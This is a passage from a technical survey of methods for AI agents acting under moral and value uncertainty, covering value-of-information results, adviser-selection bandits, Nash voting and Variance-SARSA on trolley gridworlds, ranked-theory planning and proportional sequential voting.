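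The agent would also need to check that each prompt represents its theory fairly. GPT-4o-mini's preference for staying in lane under the consequentialist prompt might be a reasonable response to the risk of collisions, or it might reflect only what the model associates with the word "consequentialist".

Using different models would provide some independence, but less if they were trained on much the same text. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges the moral judgements of several models and then adjusts the models that persistently disagree with the consensus. This may correct models that misunderstand a theory, but it also removes some of the independence that makes it useful to ask several.

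Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to any merging of scores because deliberation can change the options the agent thinks it has. In one of his examples, a care-home resident with severe cognitive impairment resists essential treatment and endangers the people around him. Sedation would prevent harm but could take away his dignity, and leaving him alone would respect his autonomy but keep no one safe. A robot that considered these objections together might settle on a light dose, gentle guidance and constant reassurance. An agent that only averaged the scores for "sedate" and "don't sedate" would never find this option. Yaacov's alternative is only a conceptual design, so nobody yet knows whether a machine following it would deliberate well.

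Yaacov also points out that the moral advice in Dubey and colleagues' system affects how the agent pursues its task but not whether it does so. An agent with the worthy aim of launching a weather balloon should give it up if every launch site would destroy a village's only source of clean water. The robot can only move up, down, left or right, and the car can only go straight on or change lanes, so neither could refuse its task even if it were wrong according to all five approaches.

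## Deciding whom to ask and when to stop asking

An agent can often ask another question before it decides, whichever rule it uses to combine its advisers' judgements. Answers take time and money, so the agent needs a way to work out how much another answer is worth.

### What an answer is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information about the facts cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. If *x* is what the agent might learn, the information is worth

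Σₓ *P*(*x*) maxₐ EU(*a* | *x*) − maxₐ EU(*a*).

The first term is the expected utility of learning *x* and then choosing, and the second is the expected utility of choosing now. The difference can't be negative, because an agent that has learned *x* can always ignore it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) points out that the theorem can fail, for instance when other people respond to the agent's enquiries. A landowner who hears that the fund is surveying his marsh may raise the price.

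The same calculation works for information about values if the advisers' scores share a unit. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all mark out of 10, so the school leads with 6.3. If the fund could find out who is right, it would build the clinic if Ana is right and the wetland if Ben or Chloe is. It would score 10 either way, so finding out is worth 3.7 points. All of that gain comes from learning whether Ana is right, because Ben and Chloe both put the wetland first. Learning only whether Chloe is right would be worth 1.5 points.

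### Learning by trying things

People can also learn what they value by experience. In the theory of adaptive utility, which Cyert and DeGroot proposed and Houlding developed, an unknown "state of mind" determines a person's true preferences. If she has only one decision to make, she acts on her expected utility function. Over several decisions, she may do better by starting with an option that looks worse but teaches her more about her preferences.

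Houlding gives the example of a woman choosing fruit for lunch. An apple is worth 1 to her. She has never eaten a banana, and thinks one would be worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.9. Eating one gives her an impression of which value is right, and that impression is correct 70% of the time. For one lunch she should have the apple. For two lunches she should have apples both times, since they are worth 2 and starting with a banana is worth 1.95. For three lunches she should start with a banana, which is worth 3.02, while three apples are worth 3. What she learns from the banana is worth more when she has more lunches left in which to use it.

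In another of Houlding's examples, a woman owns a machine that works half the time. She can replace it with a perfect one for 1.5 now, 1 in the next period or 0.5 in the one after, but she doesn't know how much the breakdowns will bother her. If she had to act on her present expectations throughout, she would replace it at once. Her best plan is to keep it for one period and then replace it only if the breakdowns turn out worse than she expected, which reduces her expected loss from 1.5 to 1.42.

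Uncertainty about values also affects how useful facts are. Suppose two boxes hold different prizes, one worth 1 to you and the other worth 0. If you know which prize you want, learning which box holds it is worth 0.5. If you think you are equally likely to want either prize, learning which box holds which is worth nothing. Similarly, the fund could waste money by surveying its sites in detail before it knows what it wants from them. However, Houlding also gives a case in which becoming surer of your values makes facts less useful, because you become surer that both prizes are equally good.

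### Reflecting before acting

London and Mohseni prove a result like Good's for an agent that thinks harder about what its options involve. The agent takes an option *A*, distinguishes two versions of it that it had previously lumped together, and decides how much it values each. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values it will then assign, and *q* the probability that *A* would have turned out to be the first version. Their main assumption is a reflection principle:

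*U*₀(*A*) = E[*q**u*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂].

The agent's present value for the option equals the value the agent expects to assign it after reflection. If the agent also thinks the two versions might differ in value, reflecting on its best option has strictly positive expected value.

For example, the fund values the school at 6.3 and has not considered whether it would be a primary school or a technical college, which are equally likely. It expects that after talking to local families it will value one at 7.3 and the other at 5.3, but it doesn't know which will be which. The average is still 6.3, as the reflection principle requires. The fund will then choose the better version and get 7.3 instead of 6.3, so the conversations are worth 1. If there were only a 50% chance that the versions differed at all, the conversations would be worth 0.5.

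The conversations help in this example only because the fund can choose between the versions. If the local council decided what kind of school to open, the conversations would be worth nothing. The theorem therefore depends as much on discovering new options as on learning about values. The reflection principle can also fail. If the fund knows that everyone who spends a week with the school's supporters comes back rating it higher, it values the school less now than it expects to later, and that later value is poor evidence of what the school is worth.

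Reflection may also make an exchange rate between values unnecessary. London and Mohseni consider somebody torn between two options, each better by one of her values. If she looks more closely at one option, she may find a version that is better by both values, so she doesn't need to decide how much each value counts. The fund might find that a school with a nurse and a restored marsh pleases all three advisers more than any of the original projects. But the theorem shows only that there is some chance of this if the agent's beliefs allow for it, and the chance could be tiny.

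### When two kinds of information conflict

In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) argues that an agent can't always welcome both information about the facts and information about how it ought to choose. In his first example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or gamble it on a fair coin for a mug worth 96. She thinks two theories of rational choice are equally likely to be right. One is expected utility. The other permits risk aversion and treats a probability *p* of getting at least a certain amount as if it were *p*². On the second theory, the gamble is worth only (1/2)² × 96 = 24. An oracle offers to tell her for free which theory is right.

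| | Expected utility | Risk-averse theory | Average | Average, using each theory only where it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle and obey | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Both theories rank gambling above asking. Each treats asking like choosing at random, because Rita might hear that the other theory is right and act on it. Any rule that follows the theories when they agree therefore excludes asking.

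The fund would make the same mistake if it asked its advisers to score the plan "find out who is right and do what she says". Ana would score it 4, because it has a 60% chance of ending in the wetland, and Ben and Chloe would each score it 6. They gave the same scores to drawing an adviser at random. The weighted total is 5.2, less than the school's 6.3, so the fund would turn down free information that is really worth 3.7. Russell's remedy is to use each theory's judgements only for the cases in which that theory is right. Ana's low opinion of the wetland then doesn't count against building it when Ana is wrong. The last column of the table shows that the oracle is worth consulting under this method.

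But the remedy leads to a new problem. Rico is unsure which of the same two theories is right. He can keep 23 or take a gamble that pays 23 if expected utility is right. If the risk-averse theory is right, the gamble pays 96 after two heads, 0 after a head and then a tail, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. The two options are equally good under expected utility, so his choice depends on the risk-averse theory. Before any coin is tossed, the gamble is worth (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22 under that theory, so Rico should keep his 23. Once he has seen the first coin, the gamble is worth 24 after heads and 32 after tails, so he will gamble either way. If he looks at the coin, he will therefore take a gamble that he now thinks he should refuse, so he should decline to look, even for free.

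Russell doesn't know which kind of information should give way. The conflict arises because Rico takes seriously a theory that sometimes advises people to avoid facts. Russell leaves open the possibility that both kinds of information have value when the only doubt is about how good outcomes are. The fund is in this position if all three advisers accept expected utility. Which adviser is right is then just another unknown in an ordinary expected-utility calculation, and Good's theorem covers it.

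### The hidden utility bandit

A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice between "arms" with unknown pay-offs. Freedman and colleagues adapt it to an agent that must rely on advisers to find out what its pay-offs are worth. Their hidden utility bandit consists of:

- a set of items, each with a utility that the agent can't see;
- a set of arms, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities;
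- a set of advisers, each with a reliability *β* (as in the Boltzmann model) and a fee;
- a rule for picking the two items an adviser will compare, which in their experiments is random;
- a discount factor.

As with the fruit machine described earlier, at each step the agent either pulls an arm and receives an item, or pays an adviser's fee and learns which of two items the adviser prefers. It tries to maximise its expected discounted utility after subtracting fees.

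Their main example is a program that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to her, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1, but the program doesn't know these values. Each day the program either recommends a conference, from which the student reads one paper, or asks a professor to compare two kinds of paper. The professors charge nothing, but the student reads no paper on days when the program asks one of them.

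| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected value of a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

The program needs the values of the three kinds of paper, not just their order. If application papers were worth 6, they would still be the best kind, but ICML would beat ICLR 5.2 to 5.0.

### Why the most reliable adviser may not be the best one to ask

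The three professors have reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first answers at random. The third practically never errs, so, like any perfectly rational teacher, she can't show whether application papers are worth 8 or 6. Freedman and colleagues observe that the second professor can therefore sometimes be more informative, but her answers are so close to coin tosses that the program would need an enormous number of them to learn anything. The table compares the professors with an imaginary fourth whose *β* is 1. The last column shows roughly how many comparisons with benchmark papers the program would need before the evidence favoured 8 over 6 by 20 to 1, if 8 is correct.

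| *β* | Picks application papers if they are worth 8 | Picks them if they are worth 6 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 0.01 | 50.75% | 50.25% | 60,000 |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 18 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | no practical number is enough |

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* shows when to prefer a less reliable adviser. Before each question, its program calculates how accurate its beliefs would be, on average, after an answer from each adviser, and asks the one whose answer would make them most accurate. When the program doesn't know which of two items is better, or has very little idea how large the gap between them is, it should ask the most reliable adviser. Once it is fairly sure which is better, it can learn more from a less reliable adviser, with a *β* of about 1.

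The paper tests this with 21 simulated diners, whose *β* values are spread evenly from 0 to 4. They compare restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they cater for vegans. The program asked 100 questions in each of 100 trials. It learned the true weights more accurately than programs that always asked the most reliable diner, always asked one with a *β* of 1, or chose at random. The more it learned, the less reliable the most informative diner was.

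This advantage depends on advisers making more mistakes when options are close in value. If an adviser errs one time in five because she isn't listening, her mistakes only make her a worse source. The advantage also matters only when advisers do no more than compare options. If Ana can say how much better the clinic is, the fund can ask her instead of inferring it from her mistakes.

An agent can compare its advisers' reliability without knowing any utilities, as long as it knows which of two items is better. Freedman and colleagues show that if every adviser judges the same pair many times, the logarithm of each one's odds of picking the better item is proportional to her reliability, *β*. If Ana picks it 90% of the time and Ben 75%, their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, Ana's *β* is twice Ben's, whatever the gap in utility between the two items.

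### How many questions the agent needs

Freedman and colleagues give two bounds on the number of questions. Let *p* be the chance of a correct answer in the worst case, when the least reliable adviser judges the closest pair. An agent that needs *r* correct answers will also receive *r*(1 − *p*)/*p* wrong ones on average. For example, if it needs 30 correct answers and *p* is 0.75, it will receive an average of 10 wrong ones.

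For an upper bound at confidence *κ*, they divide this average by *κ*. That can't be right, because the bound would shrink as the required confidence rose. At 90% confidence, it allows only 11 questions, too few to contain 30 correct answers. Their proof relies on Markov's inequality, which justifies dividing by 1 − *κ* instead. With at least 90% confidence, the agent then receives fewer than 100 wrong answers, so it needs fewer than 130 questions in total.

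The second bound is the least number of questions that will produce at least one correct answer about every pair. The printed formula becomes negative when *κ* is greater than *p*. The usual calculation gives log(1 − *κ*)/log(1 − *p*) questions for each pair, which rounds up to 2 in this example. Since *N* items form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, 3 items need 6 questions and 10 items need 90. Getting one correct answer about each pair is a very weak requirement, because the agent can't tell which of its answers are correct. The bounds also ignore what the agent wants to decide, which may not depend on most of the pairs.

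### Planning when to ask

Freedman and colleagues turn the bandit into a partially observable Markov decision process to decide when the agent should ask. The hidden state, which never changes, consists of the true utility function and the probabilities of each arm's items. Pulling an arm yields its expected utility and reveals an item, while asking an adviser incurs the fee and reveals her answer.

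An exact solution would take far too long to compute, so Active Teacher Selection looks for a good plan by simulation. The planner draws a possible state from the agent's current beliefs, plays out a series of pulls and questions as if that state were true, and repeats this many times. It stores the results in a tree of possible futures. Where a branch ends, it assumes that the agent will keep pulling the arm that then looks best. The agent takes the first step with the highest average result, observes what happens, and plans again. With enough simulations, the agent's choice approaches the best possible one, but there is no theorem on how close it gets in a fixed time.

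They tested the method on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. The naive programs spent their first 50, 100 or 200 steps pulling arms and asking questions at random, then settled on the conference that looked best. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest discounted reward and made the most accurate estimates of what papers were worth. The naive programs with 100 or 200 steps of exploration recommended the best conference about as often as Active Teacher Selection did, but earned less reward while exploring.

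Some of this advantage comes from the choice of adviser, since the naive programs could consult only the professor with a *β* of 0.01. A fairer test of the fixed schedule would have given them the best professor. Choosing whom to ask clearly mattered, because Active Teacher Selection usually failed to find the best conference when it could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time. Two of the three professors were nearly useless, so the choice would probably matter less among advisers of similar quality.

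The second experiment was a simulated trial of two COVID-19 vaccines. The advisers were a symptom survey (estimated cost $1.20, reliability 0.36), an antigen test ($42, 1.32) and a PCR test ($62, 2.54). The arms were vaccine A (worth 7.5 per patient), vaccine B (5.75) and no vaccine (5.0). Active Teacher Selection found the better vaccine with few tests. The naive programs also found it but ran far too many.

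However, a program that never ran a test and picked arms at random earned slightly more reward than Active Teacher Selection. Random picking earns about 6.1 per patient on average, so a program that quickly settled on vaccine A should have earned more. The problem had five times as many states as the conference problem, and the planner may have worked less well on it. Freedman and colleagues reply that a trial is also supposed to identify the best vaccine, which random picking never does. But then the benefit to future patients belongs in the utility function, where the planner can weigh it against the cost of tests.

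### When to stop

The program in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* stops asking when its uncertainty about the reward function, measured by entropy, falls below a set level. This can waste questions. Suppose the fund learns that Ana is wrong but still considers Ben and Chloe almost equally likely to be right. Both would build the wetland, so the fund has no reason to ask anything more.

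London and Mohseni give a decision-based rule for when to stop. If every round of reflection involves the same loss and the expected gains shrink steadily towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as that loss. Suppose the fund can ask several former trustees whether Ana understood the founder. Each is right four times in five, independently of the others.

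| Answers so far | Credence in Ana | Best project | Expected score | Value of one more answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | school | 6.3 | 1.70 |
| yes | 0.73 | clinic | 7.3 | 0.84 |
| no | 0.14 | wetland | 8.6 | 0.09 |
| yes, yes | 0.91 | clinic | 9.1 | 0 |

If getting each answer is as bad as losing 0.7 points, the fund should ask one trustee, and ask a second only if the first says yes.

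The last row shows how looking only one answer ahead can go wrong. After two trustees have said yes, a third can't change the decision, because the clinic stays ahead even if she says no. But if a third and a fourth both said no, the fund would switch back to the school, so the two answers together are worth 0.21. If answers cost only 0.05 each, the fund should keep asking, although the next answer alone is worth nothing. London and Mohseni's rule doesn't cover this case, because the gains don't shrink steadily. A planner that looks several steps ahead, like the one in Active Teacher Selection, can handle it.

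### Learning from an expert's results

Sometimes an agent can watch an expert but not question her. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown results. At each step it can learn either from its own latest action and result or from the expert's latest result, without seeing what the expert did. It picks the source that it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about which action is best. Reducing that uncertainty is a better goal than reducing uncertainty about everything, but the learner can still spend many steps distinguishing two actions that are almost equally good.

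An expert's success can be useless as evidence. Suppose the fund already knows that exactly one of its projects would do brilliantly. If it hears that another charity has done brilliantly, but not which project that charity chose, it learns nothing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues simulated 500 possible worlds that differed only in which of 50 actions produced which results. A learner that attended only to the expert never improved, while a learner that used their rule to choose its source ignored the expert. When the pattern of results also differed between worlds, the learner that chose its source lost 12% and 8% less reward through bad choices than learners that used only one source.

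Trusting a bad expert can be worse than having none. If enough of the expert's results come from actions she chose in order to mislead, the learner becomes confident of the wrong answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore have the learner keep beliefs about how the expert chooses actions, and update them together with its beliefs about the world. They assume that she can choose bad actions but can't fake their results.

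Their learner is uncertain only about facts, because it can see how good each result was. An agent that is uncertain about its values can't see this, so it can learn from experience what a clinic achieves but not what the achievement is worth. It can still choose a source by the same principle, according to what the source would reveal about the best action.

### Advisers who want different things

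Freedman and colleagues assume that all the advisers share one utility function and differ only in reliability and cost. This assumption suits the founder's three employees. But suppose Ana and Ben are donors with the same *β*, and whenever the agent asks, Ana prefers the clinic and Ben prefers the wetland. If the agent asks them equally often, their answers cancel out, and it will conclude that the two projects are about equally good and the choice hardly matters, even though each donor thinks it matters a great deal.

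Choosing whom to ask then makes the result unfair as well as inaccurate. If Ben is easier to reach, the agent will hear from him more often and drift towards favouring the wetland. Freedman and colleagues warn that even when advisers share the same values, estimates of their reliability could correlate with seniority, education or culture, so that the agent rarely asks some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the agent distributes its questions.

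An agent whose advisers are donors has to learn a separate utility function for each of them, so it can't replace questions to Ben with more questions to Ana. What it needs to ask also depends on how it will combine the answers. For a random draw, it needs to know only each donor's favourite project. For Nash bargaining, it also needs to know how much each donor would lose if talks failed. If the advisers are moral theories, consulting one theory further shows more of what it implies but not whether it is true.

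Asking donors why they want something may be more useful than asking how much they want it. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first, each sees only a choice between fighting over it and dividing it. When they talk, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they care about. In a model of bargaining over something with two parts, London and Mohseni prove that both sides expect to gain from learning how much each values the parts, provided there is some chance that they value them differently. The gains are largest when their priorities are opposite. If Ana cares about the clinic's patients and Ben cares about the marsh the clinic would cover, asking for their reasons might lead the fund to a different site for the clinic, an option it would not have found by comparing the original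 three projects.

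## Acting over many steps

Suppose the fund could spend part of this year's money on training nurses. All three advisers deduct 1 point for this spending, but trained nurses would raise the value of a clinic next year from 10 to 12 for Ana. If Ana were choosing next year's project, she would score the training at +1. But the agent will choose the project, and if it compromises on the school, the nurses will have nowhere to work, so the training is worth −1 by Ana's own values.

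An adviser judging an action has to allow for what the agent will do afterwards, which depends on the other advisers too. A rule that works tolerably for a single choice can also go badly wrong when the agent uses it repeatedly. Ecoffet and Lehman make this point in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* about drawing an adviser at random and following its judgement. If an agent with 0.1% credence in a theory that favours some catastrophe draws again at every step, the risk of catastrophe reaches 63% after 1,000 steps.

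### Scoring actions under the compromise policy

Ecoffet and Lehman give the agent a credence *c*ᵢ in each moral theory and a choiceworthiness function *W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which is how good it is on theory *i* to take action *a* in state *s* and arrive in state *s*′. The value of an action on that theory is

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = E[Σₜ *γ*ᵢᵗ *W*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)],

where *γ*ᵢ is the discount factor. The agent starts in *s* with action *a* and from then on follows the compromise policy, which is whatever the combined theories lead it to do. In the fund's case, Ana's *Q* for training nurses is −1.

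If the theories share a unit, the agent can use Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*W*ᵢ as its reward function and learn in the usual way. Ecoffet and Lehman propose two methods for theories that don't share a unit.

### Nash voting

The first method treats the decision as a game between learning programs, one for each theory. Every program has the same budget of votes for an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. At each step, each program casts a positive or negative number of votes on every action, and the absolute values of those numbers are subtracted from its budget. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the agent's credence in that program's theory, adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If a program casts more votes than it has left, the agent scales them down to fit the remaining budget, and the program has none for the rest of the episode. The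 programs train against each other, each trying to get the best total result for its own theory. The method is named after Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

The agent could give bigger budgets to the theories it trusts more, rather than multiplying their votes by its credences. Ecoffet and Lehman show that the result can then depend on how the theories are divided, if casting *n* votes uses *n*² of the budget. A budget of *b* then gives √*b* votes, so with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory, utilitarianism wins by 0.77 votes to 0.63. But if the duty-based theory is split into two versions with credence 0.2 each, they get √0.2 votes each, or 0.89 together, and utilitarianism loses. Multiplying the votes by the credences avoids this.

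### Variance-SARSA

Programs in Nash voting can exaggerate. A program whose theory slightly prefers one action may spend everything on it. The second method removes this freedom by calculating the votes from the *Q* values, using variance normalisation. Over many steps, the agent has to decide which scores to include when it calculates the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman average over the states that the agent visits under its own policy. If there are *k* actions and *μ*ᵢ(*s*) is the average of *Q*ᵢ over them in state *s*, then

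*σ*ᵢ² = Eₛ[(1/*k*) Σₐ (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*))²],

and in each state the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ *c*ᵢ (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / √(*σ*ᵢ² + *ε*).

The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero when a theory rates all actions equally in every state. Because *σ*ᵢ is a single number for the whole task, a theory has more influence in states where its ratings of the actions differ more.

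The two methods are related. The programs in Nash voting would cast exactly these votes if they had to vote in line with their theories' real values, if each vote used up an amount of their budget equal to its square, and if the sequence of states were fixed.

To learn the *Q* values, the agent moves its estimate of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) after each step towards the target

*y*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*ᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′),

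where *a*′ is the action it really takes next. Usually that is the winner of the vote. Early in training the agent also tries a random action one time in ten, and this share falls to zero by the end. SARSA, the older algorithm that the method adapts, is short for "state, action, reward, state, action".

### Trolleys on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit *X* people, with *X* between 1 and 10, unless the agent walks to a switch and diverts it towards somebody else. Under utilitarianism, everyone who is hurt counts, whereas under the duty-based theory only the people the agent hurts by acting count, and pushing a man onto the tracks is worse than using the switch.

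| Grid | Theory | Do nothing | Switch | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Utilitarian | −*X* | −1 | none |
| | Duty-based | 0 | −1 | none |
| Double | Utilitarian | −*X* | −2 | push: −1 |
| | Duty-based | 0 | −1 | push: −4 |
| Doomsday | Utilitarian | −*X* | −1 | doomsday: −300 |
| | Duty-based | 0 | −1 | doomsday: −10 |

In the classic grid, the stakes had no effect on the outcome of Nash voting. Each program had only one decision to vote on and used all its votes, so the theory with more credence won whether one person or ten stood on the track. In another version, the agent faced two trolleys in a row with one budget of votes, and didn't know in advance how many people the second would threaten. The programs learned to save some votes if the first trolley threatened few people, so the stakes made some difference.

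Variance voting responded to the stakes even with one trolley, though how strongly it responds depends on what the agent met in training. If we count only the moment of decision, *σ* is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for the duty-based theory. An agent with equal credence in the two theories should therefore use the switch once *X* is above 6.2. But if *X* had ranged up to 100 in training, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 58, and the agent would let 50 people die to avoid harming one.

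The double grid tests whether a voting method will compromise by using the switch. This isn't the best option under either theory, but it hurts far fewer people than doing nothing when *X* is large, and it is much better than pushing under the duty-based theory. Apart from a few stray cases, Nash voting either pushed or did nothing, whichever was better under the theory with the higher credence. It sometimes compromised when the programs had trained without information about which theory their opponent represented, so its failure to compromise was partly due to each program's ability to predict its opponent perfectly. Variance voting used the switch whenever the credences were fairly close.

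Variance voting did worse on the doomsday grid. Neither theory would ever recommend doomsday, but its presence raises *σ* to about 140 for utilitarianism and only 4.5 for the duty-based theory. Utilitarianism then has hardly any influence on the choice between the other two actions, and the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously used the switch. By the calculation above, it would need a credence of 0.78 in utilitarianism to use the switch even for ten people. Nash voting was unaffected. The designers could delete an option that no theory recommends, but they would have to restore doomsday as soon as the agent gave a little credence to a theory that favoured it.

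These results are rough, but they show what the methods tend to do. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once. Several Nash voting runs never settled, and Ecoffet and Lehman chose by eye which stage of training to show. Variance-SARSA can also fail to settle, because *σ* depends on the states the agent visits, which depend on its policy, which depends on *σ*. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which taking either of two branches shifts influence to the theory that prefers the other, so the agent switches back and forth for ever. A policy that took each branch half the time would be stable, but Variance-SARSA always takes the winning action. They outline a variant that might learn such a policy, but did not test it.

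### Why ordinary Q-learning is too optimistic

In the last grid, a guard protects the man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie doesn't matter under utilitarianism and is mildly wrong under the duty-based theory. Lying and then not pushing makes no sense under either theory, since it breaks a duty and saves nobody.

An agent that learned its values by ordinary Q-learning often did just that. Q-learning uses a different target:

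*y*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*ᵢ maxₐ′ *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′).

Using the maximum is right for an agent with one reward function, because the agent will take the best next action by that function. With several theories, using the maximum assumes that the agent will follow theory *i* from the next step onwards. Researchers call this the illusion of control. The utilitarian votes supported the lie as though the push would follow, but at the next step the duty-based theory outvoted the push. Ana would make the same mistake if she scored the nurses at +1. Variance-SARSA lied without pushing only in rare cases, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to imperfect training.

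### Planning with ranked theories

Both of these methods require numbers from each theory and judge an action by its average result. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) drops both requirements. Its Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process is a Markov decision process with a starting state, a fixed number of steps, and a set of moral theories. The designers rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences.

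Each theory specifies what information it needs, how to read that information from each step, how to combine it when results are uncertain, and which totals are better. Utilitarianism uses a number, and the agent takes its expected value. An absolute ban on stealing uses a "yes" or "no", and a policy breaks the ban if it has any chance of leading to theft.

The agent chooses between policies using a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggests judging a decision by how one would look back on it after each possible outcome. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret the lives it might have saved. If it researches the drug and fails, it will have nothing to regret, because the risk was worth taking at the time.

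To make this precise, call a complete sequence of states and actions a history. For each policy *π* and each history *h* that could result from it, the program writes down the argument that following *π* was right even though it led to *h*. An argument for a rival policy *π*′, based on history *h*′, attacks this one if some theory meets two conditions:

1. It ranks *h*′ above *h*.
2. It also expected *π*′ to do better than *π* when the agent made its choice.

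Under the second condition, a policy isn't faulted for bad luck. An attack fails if *π* is preferable under a higher-ranked theory. The policy's non-acceptability is the probability that it ends in a history open to attack, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

The main example is an old one in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, his next delivery is two hours away and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing at once has an expected value of −5 and waiting throughout has an expected value of −8.4.

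Here Hal has only those two policies to choose from. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.84, and the utilitarian can then object that everyone might have lived if he had stolen the insulin. If he steals, every history violates the ban on stealing, so the non-acceptability is 1. If the two theories rank equally, Hal should wait. If utilitarianism ranks first, it blocks the ban's attacks and he should steal.

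The paper's printed formula differs from this description. It multiplies the probability of each history by the number of attacks on it, so stealing scores 3 instead of 1 only because waiting has three possible histories from which to attack it. The score would change if the designer divided the futures more finely.

The planning algorithm first searches outward from the starting state. For each state and time, it keeps every combination of results that no other combination beats on all the theories at once. It then applies the argument test to the remaining policies. Kolker and colleagues ran the algorithm on a longer version of the story, with ten-minute steps, a risk of arrest and the option of leaving Carla some money.

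| Theories | Hal's plan | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | steal | 0.109 | 52 |
| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | wait at home | 0 | 53 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | steal | 0 | 66 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's and a ban on stealing, all equal | steal | 0.237 | 70 |
| Hal's welfare and "steal only if you pay", equal, then Carla's | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 77 |

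The paper interprets the last two rows as showing that paying makes the theft more acceptable. But Carla's welfare also ranked lower in the last run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of paying.

The problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the search still examined 84% of them. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. Ranking theories is also crude, because when Carla's welfare comes first, the smallest risk to her outweighs near-certain death for Hal.

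Kolker and colleagues extend the method to include ordinary goals and costs. For a program that invests a company's money, the policy rated morally best could be to give to charity at every step until the company is bankrupt. They therefore set a budget and discard any policy whose expected cost exceeds it, so the program can give for a while and still finish its job.

### Sharing decisions across rounds

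None of this guarantees that an adviser with a large share of the decision ever gets her way. For example, the donor Ana might hold 40% of the shares, while two other donors, Ben and Chloe, hold the other 60% and both rank the wetland first. If the fund takes a majority vote every year, it will build a wetland every year, and after ten grants none will have gone to Ana's first choice.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, look for rules that prevent this. In each round, every voter approves one or more options. Their basic requirement is that if 40% of the voters agree in every round, they should get about 40% of the decisions, rounded down. If they agree in only half the rounds, they should get about 20%. In the weaker versions it is enough that somebody in the group approves each of those decisions. In the stronger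 versions a single member must approve that many. Three rules meet requirements of this kind:

- **Sequential Phragmén** treats each decision as a load of 1 that its supporters carry between them. It picks the option that can spread its load so that the most burdened carrier ends up with the least. Voters who have recently won already carry a load, so others get their turn.
- **The Method of Equal Shares** gives each voter 1 unit of money and charges *n*/*T* for each decision, where *n* is the number of voters and *T* the number of rounds. Supporters split the price as evenly as their remaining money allows, and the rule picks the option with the smallest maximum payment.
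- **Proportional Approval Voting** considers all the rounds together. It picks the sequence that maximises the sum over voters of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*U*ᵢ, where *U*ᵢ is the number of decisions voter *i* approves. A voter's tenth win therefore counts a tenth as much as another voter's first.

Sequential Phragmén needs no knowledge of the future, the Method of Equal Shares needs the number of rounds, and Proportional Approval Voting needs every vote in advance. Of the three, only Proportional Approval Voting meets the strongest requirement, because no rule that decides each round as it comes can meet it. Deciding this way can also be wasteful. In one example with seven voters and seven rounds, two voters agree with each other only in the first two rounds. Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares both give those rounds to the other five voters, then give each of the two a later round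 of her own. If the pair had won the first two rounds instead, each would have been satisfied with two rounds rather than one, and the five would have won as many rounds as before.

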